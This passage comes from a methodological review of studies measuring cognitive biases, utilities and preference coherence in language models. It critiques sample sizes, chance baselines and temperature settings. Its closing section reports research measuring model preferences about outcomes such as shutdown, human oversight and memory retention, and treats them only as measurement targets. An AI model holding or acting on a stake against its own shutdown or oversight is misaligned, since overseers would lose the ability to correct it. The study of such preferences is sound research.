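The pooled analysis supports an average effect across these five wordings, but the analysis by wording leaves open whether the model would show an effect on other wordings. Neither average describes the data very well, because one wording has a large effect and the other four have a mean of 2.5 points. The most useful next step would be to find out how that one wording differs from the rest.

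Pooling can easily produce a false alarm. Suppose the average effect over all possible wordings were zero, but individual wordings varied as much as these five. The pooled analysis would then find a significant effect in about 43% of experiments, instead of the intended 5%. Forster and Dickinson simulated this problem in psychology in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that standard tests could, in extreme cases, produce false alarms at ten or more times the intended rate.

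More responses to the same wordings would hardly help. The standard error depends on two sources of variation:

standard error² = (variance between wordings + sampling variance within each wording) / number of wordings

With 100 responses to each version, the sampling variance of each effect is about 50 squared points. The observed variance is 312.5, which leaves 262.5 for real differences between wordings. The table shows the standard error for other designs, assuming the same real differences.

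| Wordings | Responses to each version | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 7.9 |
| 5 | Unlimited | 7.2 |
| 20 | 25 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 3.6 |

Every design except the unlimited one uses 1,000 responses in total. Spreading them over 100 wordings would be enough to detect a mean effect of 10 points, while unlimited responses to five wordings would not. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends comparing conditions item by item when the same items appear in both, and warns that large numbers of non-independent responses make it easy to reach statistical significance.

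Jev had a 54% error rate across 15,000 responses to 30 conjunction scenarios. If the responses were all independent, the standard error would be 0.4 points. But Jev was always right or always wrong on 20 of the scenarios, so the standard error across scenarios is at least about 8 points. Jev's error rate on scenarios of this kind in general could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 70%.

### The rate that guessing would give

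A test with many items can still be hard to interpret if its score has no baseline. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models on eight biases. They wrote 220 scenarios with gaps for details such as a person's trade, filled the gaps in each scenario in 25 ways, and presented every version at five levels of detail. They collected over 2.8 million responses, and the average rate of biased answers ranged from 17.8% to 57.3%.

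For a claim about one bias in one model, the number of scenarios matters more than the 2.8 million responses. Knipper and colleagues wrote 20 to 40 scenarios for each bias. A bias with 20 scenarios has 2,500 prompts, but if the answer depended only on the scenario, those prompts would give no more information than 20 independent answers. The standard error could then be as high as 11 points, instead of the 1 point that 2,500 independent answers would give.

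Knipper and colleagues illustrate each of the eight biases with an example. Six of the examples have two options, one of which counts as biased, so guessing would give a biased answer half the time. In another, people laugh as someone enters a room, and the question is whether this is good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased, so guessing would give a biased answer 67% of the time. The answer to the anchoring example is a number, and there is no obvious guessing rate.

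If the test scenarios had similar options, a model that guessed would choose the biased answer about 52% of the time on average over the seven biases other than anchoring. The highest reported rate, 57.3%, is close to that, and the lowest, 17.8%, is much lower. This range alone therefore doesn't show that the models are biased. A model can also lower its score by giving irrelevant answers, because they count as not biased.

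A model can be biased even if it gives the biased answer less than half the time. Suppose a model gives a certain answer in 5% of responses to a neutral scenario and in 30% after the researcher adds a suggestive detail that should not matter. The detail has affected the model's answers, although the model still usually gives the other one. Another model might give the "biased" answer 60% of the time with or without the detail, so the detail has no effect. Telling these cases apart requires a neutral control version, but Knipper and colleagues' score is the share of all responses that are biased.

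The results for individual biases are more informative than the averages. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, averaged 43% biased answers over all eight biases, but its rate was 73.8% on framing and only 0.9% on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

Even 73.8% does not prove that framing was responsible. In the framing example, one surgeon has an 11% mortality rate and another has an 83% success rate. The first is better, since 89% of their patients survive, so choosing the second counts as biased. But a model that always chose the last option would also choose the second surgeon. An experimenter could test this by keeping the order and describing the surgeons as having an 89% success rate and a 17% mortality rate. A model swayed by positive wording would now choose the first surgeon, while one that always chose the last option would still choose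 the second.

Some answers that count as biased are reasonable. In one example, an electrician and a therapist are in a room, one wearing overalls and the other dress trousers. Electricians wear overalls much more often than therapists do, so the clothes are good evidence of who is who, but Knipper and colleagues treat both people as equally likely to be the therapist. In another, the model can take 100 coins for certain or a gamble worth 150 on average. Someone who prefers the 100 coins may dislike risk, which standard decision theory allows.

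*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses both controls and chance rates. It defines bias as the difference between a model's responses with and without a trigger. On a set of opinion questions, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B chose the option listed first 77% to 79% of the time. The rate expected by chance is 36.8%, so this is good evidence that the models favoured options listed first, though the first option might sometimes also have been the best one.

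Reversing the order of the items separates the effect of position from that of content, but this test also needs a baseline. When Huang, Zhang and colleagues had the three models compare pairs of items in both orders, the order affected 30%, 56% and 66% of the choices. A model that chose at random would change its choice in half of the pairs, so 30% and 56% don't show a preference for either position. To find one, a researcher would have to check whether the changed choices mostly favoured the same position.

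### Preferences and beliefs

An average over many kinds of bias can also combine questions with different norms. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) put 16 questions from classic experiments to 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They reported results separately for the six questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and the ten about beliefs, such as estimates of probability. They classed each answer as rational, human-like or neither.

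One pair of preference questions comes from Kahneman and Tversky. In the first version, people receive $1,000 and then choose between an even chance of winning another $1,000 and a sure gain of $500. In the second, they receive $2,000 and choose between an even chance of losing $1,000 and a sure loss of $500. In both versions, the gamble leaves them with either $1,000 or $2,000, and the sure option leaves them with $1,500. But most people choose the sure gain in the first version and the gamble in the second.

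On the preference questions, larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers. Claude 3 Opus did so on four of the six questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku on three and the older Claude 2 on one. On the belief questions, larger and more advanced models were less human-like and more often correct. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. Google's models gave more human-like answers than OpenAI's on the preference questions, and Meta's gave more human-like answers than OpenAI's on the belief questions.

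With so few questions, some of these differences could be due to chance. If two models were equally likely to give human-like answers, a gap as large as four out of six versus one out of six would occur about a quarter of the time, and a gap as large as ten out of ten versus two out of ten would occur less than one time in a thousand. But this calculation assumes that the questions are independent, and four of the ten belief questions test the same bias, the tendency to expect past trends to continue.

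Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback made the larger models' preferences more human-like, and that more data and computing power made their beliefs more accurate. The same pattern could appear if larger models simply remembered more of the published literature on these questions. That literature usually gives the correct answer to a belief question, but for a preference question it often reports what most people choose.

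A forecasting task provides some evidence against recall as the whole explanation. Bini and colleagues showed models 40 values from a random process and asked them to predict the next ones. The process follows the equation:

next value = μ + ρ × current value + random shock

ρ measures persistence, which is how much of the current value carries over to the next. If μ is 0, ρ is 0.5 and the current value is 40, the best forecast is 20. Someone who thinks ρ is 0.8 will predict 32. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash overestimated persistence, as people do, while the larger models from the same companies came close to the true value. A model cannot have memorized the next value of a newly generated sequence, but it may have learned a general method for such forecasts.

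In a task where models chose how much to invest after seeing a chart of a stock's price, the larger models relied more on the chart's visually striking features, as people do. The results of these two tasks fit the pattern from the classic questions, but the tasks covered only six of the 12 models, all of them now old.

Researchers still give newer models classic questions. In *Money Illusion in Large Language Models*, Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione tested six models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on twelve survey scenarios from 1997. Money illusion is the tendency to think in terms of sums of money without allowing for inflation. Twelve scenarios are a small sample, and the models may have seen them in training.

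### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Even a good sample of wordings can't show where a bias comes from. Two released models usually differ both in pretraining, when they learn to predict text, and in fine-tuning, when they later learn from examples of instructions and answers, so comparing their answers can't show which stage produced a difference. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) varied the two stages separately.

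The tests covered 32 biases, most with 200 scenarios each. Each score is the difference between a model's answers with and without a feature meant to trigger the bias, on a scale from −1 to 1. In an anchoring test, for example, the neutral version asks what percentage to allocate, while the other first asks whether the allocation should be more than 74%. A model that always favours high percentages would score zero, because it would choose them in both versions.

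Itzhak and colleagues first measured how much of a bias comes from chance during training. They fine-tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, three times each on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that determines things like the order of the examples. Some biases stayed about the same, while others were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. A bias score from a single training run can therefore mislead, as can one from a single wording. The scores averaged over three seeds still had correlations of 0.49 and 0.59 with those of the original fine-tuned models, so the overall pattern of biases was partly reproducible.

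Itzhak and colleagues then swapped the datasets, fine-tuning OLMo on the one normally used for T5 and T5 on the one normally used for OLMo, again with three seeds. If biases came mainly from fine-tuning data, models that shared a dataset should have similar bias profiles, but if they came mainly from pretraining, each model should keep its profile after the swap.

To compare the two groupings, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured how well the points clustered. One of their measures, the silhouette score, works as follows for each model:

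silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here *a* is a model's average distance to the others in its group, and *b* is its average distance to the models in the other group. A score near 1 means the two groups are clearly separate, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

| Grouping | Silhouette, one score per bias | Silhouette, separate scores for scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Same fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
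| Same pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |

Pretraining predicted a model's bias profile better than fine-tuning data did, but the groups overlapped a lot. With one score per bias, the profiles of models with different pretraining were only about 12% further apart than those of models with the same pretraining. For fine-tuning data, the difference was about 4%. This supports the claim that pretraining matters more than fine-tuning data, but not the claim that pretraining fully determines the profile.

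Fine-tuning also had large effects. One test used valid arguments to measure belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Before fine-tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03, neither significantly different from zero. The original fine-tuned versions scored −0.32 for OLMo and 0.50 for T5. After the swap, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models still had positive scores. Fine-tuning therefore brought out a bias that was barely measurable before, while the pretrained model largely determined its direction. Itzhak and colleagues describe this as a latent bias that comes from pretraining and that fine-tuning modifies.

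The swap gives evidence about causes that answers alone can't. If two released models answer differently, any difference in their development might be responsible. When experimenters fine-tune the same pretrained model on different data and its profile mostly stays the same, the fine-tuning data is unlikely to be the profile's main source. The result is also evidence against the idea that a model builds each answer afresh from the context, because something from pretraining still affected the answers.

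However, OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as training text, and either could explain the differences in bias that the experiment attributes to pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues also used a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, and trained on only a small part of one dataset, which may have reduced the influence of the fine-tuning data. They found the same pattern in publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned. This makes the fine-tuning method a less likely explanation, although those developers did not train their versions under controlled conditions.

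The swap also does not show whether the models recite. A model could have learned during pretraining how people usually respond in psychology experiments, and it would keep that knowledge when its fine-tuning data changed. To test this, researchers could pretrain two otherwise identical models, one with and one without texts about such experiments. If the biases disappeared in the model without those texts, recall or a learned script would be the likely source. Itzhak and colleagues ruled out pretraining new models because of the cost.

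Another kind of intervention changes a model's internal activity while it answers. Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared the activity produced by prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut with that produced by prompts that warned against it. They used the difference to adjust the models' activity away from the shortcut, which reduced biased answers by 26–32%. This shows that changing the activity can reduce biased answers, but not that the activity normally causes them. Since the researchers derived the change from prompts that gave advice, it may work much like adding a warning to the prompt.

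## Forced choices, fitted utilities and graded outcomes

When a model chooses between receiving a kayak and the discovery of a new species in the Amazon, neither answer counts as a bias, because nobody can say which it ought to prefer. But a researcher can check whether thousands of such choices are consistent with one another, which they must be for the model to have coherent preferences.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made that claim about language models in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote descriptions of roughly 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a horse" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and tested 23 models. In each prompt, they gave the model two outcomes, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B".

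### From choices to utilities

*Utility Engineering* counts preferences as coherent if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that an agent that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. If both conditions hold, researchers can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number.

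Models do not always repeat their choices, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They then fitted a Thurstonian model to these shares. It treats the utility of outcome i as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and assumes that the agent chooses whichever outcome has the higher draw. If the draws are independent, the probability of choosing i over j is:

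P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Suppose two outcomes have means of 1.0 and 0.4 and variances of 0.18 each. The difference in means is 0.6, and the square root of the summed variances is also 0.6, so the agent chooses the first outcome with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. If the means were equal, the probability would be 50%.

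The full list has 510 outcomes, which make 129,795 pairs. Testing them all would take a lot of compute, so by default the method tests 2N log₂N pairs for N outcomes, about 9,200 here, prioritizing outcomes whose utilities appear close. Mazeika and colleagues then checked how well the fitted utilities predicted a model's choices on pairs left out of the fit. The predictions were right 92.0% of the time for GPT-4o and 50.3% of the time for a simulated model that answered at random.

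Transitivity can also be tested without fitting utilities. Three outcomes form three pairs, so there are 2³ = 8 possible patterns of choice, and two of these are cycles (x over y, y over z and z over x, or the reverse). Random choices would produce cycles 25% of the time. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

Mazeika and colleagues cite decisiveness as evidence of completeness. GPT-4o chose its favoured outcome in 90.3% of responses to an average pair, compared with 58.7% for the random model. Decisiveness and fit both rose with capability. Across the models, fit correlated with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, at 0.76. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

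### What a good fit supports

The Thurstonian model uses only 1,020 numbers, two for each outcome, to account for choices on 129,795 pairs, so a good fit is not guaranteed. GPT-4o's 92.0% is therefore strong evidence that its choices mostly follow a single ordering of these outcomes.

The fit does not show where the ordering comes from. A model that chose whichever statement it judged more welcome to most people would also fit well. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have similar utilities, and suspect overlapping training text is the reason.

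The utilities are also fitted to a fixed set of statements. Every outcome in the check had already appeared in other pairs used for the fit, so the check tests only new combinations of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues varied the prompts without changing the meaning of any outcome. They translated the prompts into six other languages, added typing errors and changed the labels "A" and "B", and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed much the same.

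They also asked models about gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared the utility of each gamble with the average utility of its prizes. The two were closer in more capable models. This is some evidence that the ordering extends to new outcomes, but a gamble only combines outcomes that already have utilities, without changing the outcomes themselves.

### Seven versions of one outcome

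In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) changed the outcomes by degrees. They reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should still prefer A when A has more of what makes it worth choosing.

Each outcome taken from *Utility Engineering* was given six more versions, three describing a worse outcome and three a better one. For example, one original outcome is that a human is happy for ten minutes. In the worst version, the person feels a faint flicker of contentment, and in the best, they feel happiness more intense than any they have known.

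Many outcomes do not vary in this way. A policy may simply pass or fail, for example, and people disagree about which job is better. Ajayi and colleagues ended up with 146 sets of seven versions. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote most of the text, and people picked out 35 sets for revision. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then checked every set in three ways:

- It compared the versions two at a time. Ajayi and colleagues kept the 123 sets for which at least 95% of its choices matched the intended order.
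- It judged whether each step changed only the intended property. Nine sets passed outright, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. Ajayi and colleagues kept the inconclusive ones.
- It ranked all seven versions at once, and its ranking matched the intended order for 109 sets.

Exactly 100 sets remained after all three checks, but the second check was inconclusive for at least 91 of them, so some steps may change more than one thing. In the happiness set, for example, the best version also mentions involuntary laughter and tears.

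Each of the seven versions then met the same 30 comparison statements, with 20 trials per pair, ten in each order. For one set and one comparison statement, this gives a curve of seven points, p₁ to p₇, where each point is the share of trials in which the model chose that version over the comparison. A curve passes if a better version never does worse:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇

Each model produced 100 × 30 = 3,000 curves. There were 16 configurations, counting the same model with reasoning on and with reasoning off as two.

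When models compared two versions from the same set, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Yet only 59.5% of the curves passed. A web presentation of *Incoherent Values?* shows one failure by GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model chose between the person's happiness and saving one alligator from death. At two of the six steps up in happiness, it became less likely to choose the person's happiness.

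If a model ranked version 6 above version 7, a drop from 6 to 7 would be consistent with that ranking. Neighbouring versions make up six of the 21 pairs in a set. Even if all the ordering mistakes fell on those six pairs, the models would still have ordered about 90% of neighbouring versions correctly. Ordering mistakes can therefore explain some of the failures, but probably not most of them.

### Reasoning and model size

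The table shows the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with reasoning both off and on. The last two columns give the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend.

| Model | Never falls, reasoning off (%) | Never falls, reasoning on (%) | Upward trend, reasoning off (%) | Upward trend, reasoning on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
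| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

Reasoning raised the share of passing curves in five of the six models, by 17 to 33 percentage points in the GPT-5.4 family and by 2 to 4 points in Nemotron and Opus, but lowered it in GLM-4.5 Hybrid. The average gain was about 11 points. With reasoning on, the GPT models had an output limit of 150 to 200 tokens, while the other models had 3,000. If that limit included reasoning tokens, longer reasoning might have changed the GPT models' scores further.

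Size had no consistent effect on coherence. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the smaller Nano, but also better than the full GPT-5.4, with reasoning on and off. Two small models without reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B (60.0%) and Ministral 3B (58.2%), did about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not simply emerge with scale. They suggest that distillation, training a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent than the larger one.

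Three sizes from one family are weak evidence for that suggestion. A model's 3,000 curves come from only 100 sets, and if the curves in a set tend to pass or fail together, the standard error of a score could be as high as 5 points. The result also does not directly contradict *Utility Engineering*, because the two studies measure different things. A larger model could follow one ordering more closely across hundreds of unrelated outcomes and still be less consistent across versions that differ only slightly.

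### How a curve can pass without rising

Like the bias scores, the pass rate should be compared with a baseline. If each of the seven points on a curve were 0, 0.5 or 1 at random, there would be 3⁷ = 2,187 possible curves. Only 36 of them never fall, so 1.6% would pass. The average pass rate of 59.5% is far above that.

But a curve that stays at 0 or 1 always passes. If a model would save a species from extinction rather than receive a coffee mug, it will probably do so whichever version of the rescue it reads about. The curve is then flat at 1 and passes, whether or not the model notices the improvements. A model that answered "A" to every question would also score 100%, because it would choose each version in exactly half of the trials. The only sign of the problem would be its 50% accuracy within the sets.

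Opus 4.6 with reasoning seems to have many flat curves. It has the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but the lowest share of curves with a significant upward trend, 58.0%, so at least 22% of its curves passed without such a trend. Ajayi and colleagues describe its average curve as notably flat. In contrast, at least 61% of the curves for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning had a significant upward trend but still failed. The difference between these two scores partly reflects how often the comparison statements were close enough in value for the version to matter.

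In all six models, reasoning lowered the share of curves with an upward trend. Some of its benefit may therefore come from making choices more lopsided, which leaves fewer curves able to fall.

Without reasoning, the models passed on 68% of curves about life and species but on only 38% of those about personal freedom. Flat curves could also explain this difference, because outcomes that save lives may beat most comparison statements in every version. Ajayi and colleagues instead suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in their training text about subjects such as freedom and religion, arguing that noise alone would affect all topics equally. There are only four sets about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion, too few to support a claim about whole topics.

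A fairer score would leave out the flat curves and report the percentage of the rest that pass. For example, if 30% of curves were flat, the average pass rate on the others would be (59.5 − 30)/70 = 42%.

### Twenty trials at temperature 0

Mazeika and colleagues used a temperature of 1, at which a model picks each answer about as often as its probabilities suggest. Ajayi and colleagues used a temperature of 0, at which it nearly always gives its most probable answer. A model that gives "A" a probability of 51% will then answer "A" almost every time. Repeating a trial in the same order therefore adds very little, and 20 trials, ten in each order, amount to about two observations, so most points should be close to 0, 0.5 or 1.

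There is good reason to avoid a temperature of 1 in this test, because chance alone can make an orderly model fail. Ajayi and colleagues give an example of a curve that passes, with points at 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90. If these were a model's true probabilities and each point came from 20 independent draws, the observed curve would decrease somewhere in more than half of experiments, and the model would fail the test.

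A temperature of 0 removes most of this noise but hides how close each choice was. Most shares were near 0 or 1, which at this setting could equally reflect a very slight preference or the decisive commitment that Ajayi and colleagues infer from them.

Some noise also remains because small numerical differences in the provider's computers can change the response when two options are nearly tied. One stray response in 20 raises a share from 0 to 0.05. If that happened at one point in ten, 46% of otherwise flat curves would decrease somewhere and therefore fail.

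The failures could therefore be of quite different sizes:

- A drop from 1.00 to 0.95 means that a single response changed.
- A drop from 1 to 0.5 usually means that the answer changed in one of the two orders.
- A drop from 1 to 0 means that the answer changed in both orders.

Only a drop from above 0.5 to below it produces the cycle that Ajayi and colleagues looked for, in which the model chooses A over B, B over the improved A, and the improved A over A. A drop from 1 to 0.5 is still a problem for coherent preferences, since an agent that prefers A to B should not become indifferent when A improves. A drop from 1 to 0.95 is hardly a problem.

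Even an agent that fits the Thurstonian model perfectly can fail the test. Suppose that A's mean utility is 1.0 above B's and that their variances add up to 1. The agent chooses A over B with probability Φ(1) = 84%. Now suppose that an improved version of A has a mean utility 1.1 above B's, but its utility is more variable, so the variances add up to 1.5. The agent chooses the improved version over B slightly less often, with probability Φ(1.1/√1.5) = 82%, even though its mean utility is higher.

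We don't know how many of the failures are small. Ajayi and colleagues define measures that would help, such as the number of drops too large to be sampling error, but they give no results for them. They also tested no people, so there is no human pass rate to compare with the models'. Their standard of nearly 100% is for an ideal agent.

### Trends and predictions

Two other measures are less strict. Isotonic regression finds the steadily rising or falling curve closest to the observed one. On average, this fitted curve accounted for 93% of the variation in the points. However, a curve that falls all the way would also get a perfect score, even though it would be the worst possible result for coherence.

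The Jonckheere–Terpstra test, used for the table's last two columns, detects only upward trends. It found one in 77.2% of all curves, but it treats the 20 trials as independent, which makes weak trends look strong. Suppose a model rejects every version in both orders, except that it chooses the best version when that version comes first. Only one of the 14 questions then has a different answer, and the probability that it would be one of the two about the best version by chance is 2/14, or 14%. Counting ten identical responses to each question as independent would reduce that probability to less than one in a million.

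Ajayi and colleagues also tested whether the version helps to predict choices. For each set, they fitted an equation to 80% of the pairs of versions and comparison statements, and used it to predict the rest:

log-odds of choosing version t over comparison c = α + β(t − 4) + γ_c

Here γ_c allows for some comparison statements being harder to beat than others, and β is the effect of moving up one version. The researchers scored the predictions by pairing a trial in which the model chose the graded outcome with one in which it did not, and measuring how often the equation gave the first a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. The equation scored 91.8% on average, and 66.4% when they shuffled the version numbers. The improvement over shuffling was significant for 95.1% of the sets.

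This is good evidence that the models respond to how good an outcome is and that their ordering extends, on average, to altered outcomes. It does not show that the ordering holds at every step, since GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning scored 85.4% on prediction even though three quarters of its curves failed.

Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.4 Mini's pass rate on the prediction test by 20 points, but the gap between true and shuffled version numbers hardly changed, from 25.8 to 24.9 points. For the full GPT-5.4, the gap grew from 18.4 to 22.2 points. Reasoning therefore made the choices more orderly, but there is only weak evidence that it made the models more sensitive to the improvements.

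GLM-4.5 Base, which has only been pretrained, passed on 10.1% of its curves, compared with 79.5% for GLM-4.5 Hybrid without reasoning. The web presentation describes this as strong support for the view that a base model is a mixture of many possible characters, from which later training selects. The two scores are hard to compare because Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model by the probabilities it gave to the answers, not by written answers. If they used those probabilities unchanged, the points would seldom tie, and a curve without ties has many more chances to fall. With seven different values in random order, one curve in 5,040 would pass.

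### Undecided or inconsistent

A full reversal may not come from contradictory preferences, because a forced choice produces an answer even when the agent has no preference. *Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) describes how someone can have no preference between A and B, prefer a slightly improved A+ to A, and still have no preference between A+ and B.

Suppose a person cannot decide between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician. Raising the lawyer's salary by $100 a year makes law slightly better but does not settle the question. Someone who was exactly indifferent would now choose law, since any improvement breaks a tie. The undecided person has incomplete preferences, because they neither prefer one career nor value the two equally.

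Hare's title refers to a puzzle about such preferences. A coin toss decides which of two closed boxes contains A and which contains B, and someone then adds a small bonus, the sugar, to the left box. However the coin landed, an undecided person has no preference between the contents of the two boxes. But the left box offers an even chance of A+ or B+, which looks plainly better than the right box's even chance of A or B. Hare advises taking the sugar. In the graded sets, the model can see both options, so this argument gives it no reason to choose A+ over B.

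Incomplete preferences can still be transitive. If they are, an agent that prefers A to B and A+ to A must also prefer A+ to B. Indecision therefore cannot excuse a reversal that starts from a real preference for A over B. It can explain a reversal in which the model had no preference and an irrelevant detail of the wording settled each answer. At a temperature of 0, those answers would look as firm as answers based on a real preference.

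Many curves could fail even if the model is undecided about only a few versions. Suppose a model firmly rejects the two worst versions, firmly chooses the two best and is undecided about the three in the middle. If each of those three points is 0, 0.5 or 1 at random, only 10 of the 27 possible curves pass (37%). With two undecided versions, 6 of 9 pass (67%). The observed average of 59.5% lies between these figures. However, a model that was exactly indifferent, or just sensitive to wording, could give the same results.

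The pattern of answers resembles Hare's description. The models could nearly always rank two degrees of happiness, but were less consistent when they compared happiness with the life of an alligator. Degrees of one thing are usually easier to rank than things of different kinds. But GLM-4.5 Hybrid's two drops came between versions 3 and 4 and between versions 6 and 7. To explain both, indecision would have to cover the whole range from mild, low-key happiness to the happiest moment of a person's life. That is a large improvement, and a large enough improvement should settle even an undecided agent's choice. If either drop was only a stray response or two, indecision isn't needed to explain it.

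The same question arises about GPT-4o's choice between $3,000 and a car. It answered "A" whichever option came first, but it always took the money when the sum was $10,000 and always took the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that GPT-4o expresses indifference by always answering "A". They also found that averaging over both orders, which counts such answers as choosing each option 50% of the time, improved the fit for many models. But both results are also consistent with incomplete preferences, because a large enough change in the sum would settle the choice for an undecided agent too. Offering $3,100 would be a better test, because an indifferent model should take the money, while an undecided one might still answer "A" in both orders.

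Incomplete preferences would mean that the models had not contradicted themselves, but they would not support the coherence claim in *Utility Engineering*, which counts completeness as part of coherence. High decisiveness is weak evidence of completeness when the prompt allows only two answers. Other studies let models decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offers "equal" and "depends" as answers to moral dilemmas, and *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that a neutral option rarely moved preferences by more than 5 percentage points in tests of social bias. This small shift suggests that forced choices do not distort the average much, but it does not show which individual answers were arbitrary.

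Repeating the graded comparisons at a temperature of 1 would show whether the reversed choices were close to 50/50. The position of the reversals would also help, because an undecided model should consistently reject the worst versions and choose the best, with all its reversals in a single band between them, while a model with contradictory preferences could reverse anywhere. The 3,000 curves that Ajayi and colleagues collected for each model may already be enough to check where the reversals fall.

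## The same preferences asked in different formats and looked for in behaviour

A model's forced choices can fit a single ordering of outcomes, but that ordering may depend on the question format. If the model really prefers one outcome to another, the preference should also appear when researchers ask in a different format, and in some of the model's behaviour.

### Fifteen outcomes and five instruments

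Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the outcomes and models the same and changed only the instrument, meaning the whole procedure for obtaining an answer, from the question format to the scoring. The 15 outcomes were ones that might matter to a language model, such as shutdown, human oversight, repetitive work and keeping memories between conversations. Eight models faced every outcome through five instruments, five times each:

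- Forced choice. The model chooses between two outcomes, and the researcher fits utilities to its choices.
- Numbered ramp. The model plays a game for points, but the option with the most points also brings the outcome, at a numbered level. The score is the level at which the model stops taking the points.
- Verbal ramp. The game is the same, but words describe the levels.
- Exchange rate. The model states how much of one outcome it would trade for another.
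- Self-prediction. The model predicts which of two outcomes it would choose.

Hung rescaled the scores so that each model had the same average and spread on every instrument. Generalisability analysis divides the variance in these scores among its sources. If a model objects to deletion more than the others do on every instrument, the analysis attributes the difference to the model and the outcome, but if it does so on only one, the analysis attributes the difference to the instrument as well. The table gives Hung's results for the five models with complete data, alongside invented examples.

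| Source | Example | Variance | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | All models object to deletion more than to criticism, on every instrument | 0.1883 | 17.9 |
| Instrument and outcome | All models object to deletion more on one instrument than on another | 0.3124 | 29.7 |
| Model and outcome | One model objects to deletion more than the others do, on every instrument | 0.0279 | 2.7 |
| Model, instrument and outcome | One model objects to deletion more than the others do, but only on one instrument | 0.1963 | 18.6 |
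| Repeats | A model answers the same question differently each time | 0.3279 | 31.1 |

Only the third and fourth rows describe differences between models that go beyond noise. Of those differences, 0.1963/(0.1963 + 0.0279) = 87.6% depends on the instrument, and the other 12.4% would remain if the instrument changed. Hung also simulated 200 studies in which each model answered from a single set of preferences. The instrument-dependent share in those simulations averaged 28% and never exceeded 44%, so imprecise measurement alone does not explain the 87.6%.

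The same variances show how reliably a study can measure what is distinctive about a model's preferences. With k instruments and r repeats:

reliability = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/k + 0.3279/(k × r))

Five instruments with five repeats give a reliability of 0.0279/0.0803 = 0.348, and one instrument with five repeats gives 0.0279/0.2898 = 0.096. For a reliability of 0.80, the last two terms must add up to a quarter of 0.0279, or about 0.0070. With five repeats, this requires (0.1963 + 0.0656)/0.0070, or about 38 instruments. Unlimited repeats would still require 29.

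This projection treats the five instruments as a random sample of possible instruments, but some are closely related. The average ordering of outcomes from forced choice correlated at 0.99 with the one from self-prediction, and the orderings from the two ramps correlated at 0.86 with each other. Forced choice correlated at only 0.01 with the numbered ramp and −0.29 with the verbal one. Adding more variants of forced choice would therefore produce agreement without showing whether that agreement extends to other kinds of question.

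### What the 87.6% leaves out

The 87.6% applies to differences between models, not to the preferences of any one model. If all the models had identical and perfectly stable preferences, there would be no stable differences between them, and the instrument could account for all the differences that remained. The five models were quite similar. Their orderings of the 15 outcomes, averaged over instruments, correlated at 0.62 to 0.95.

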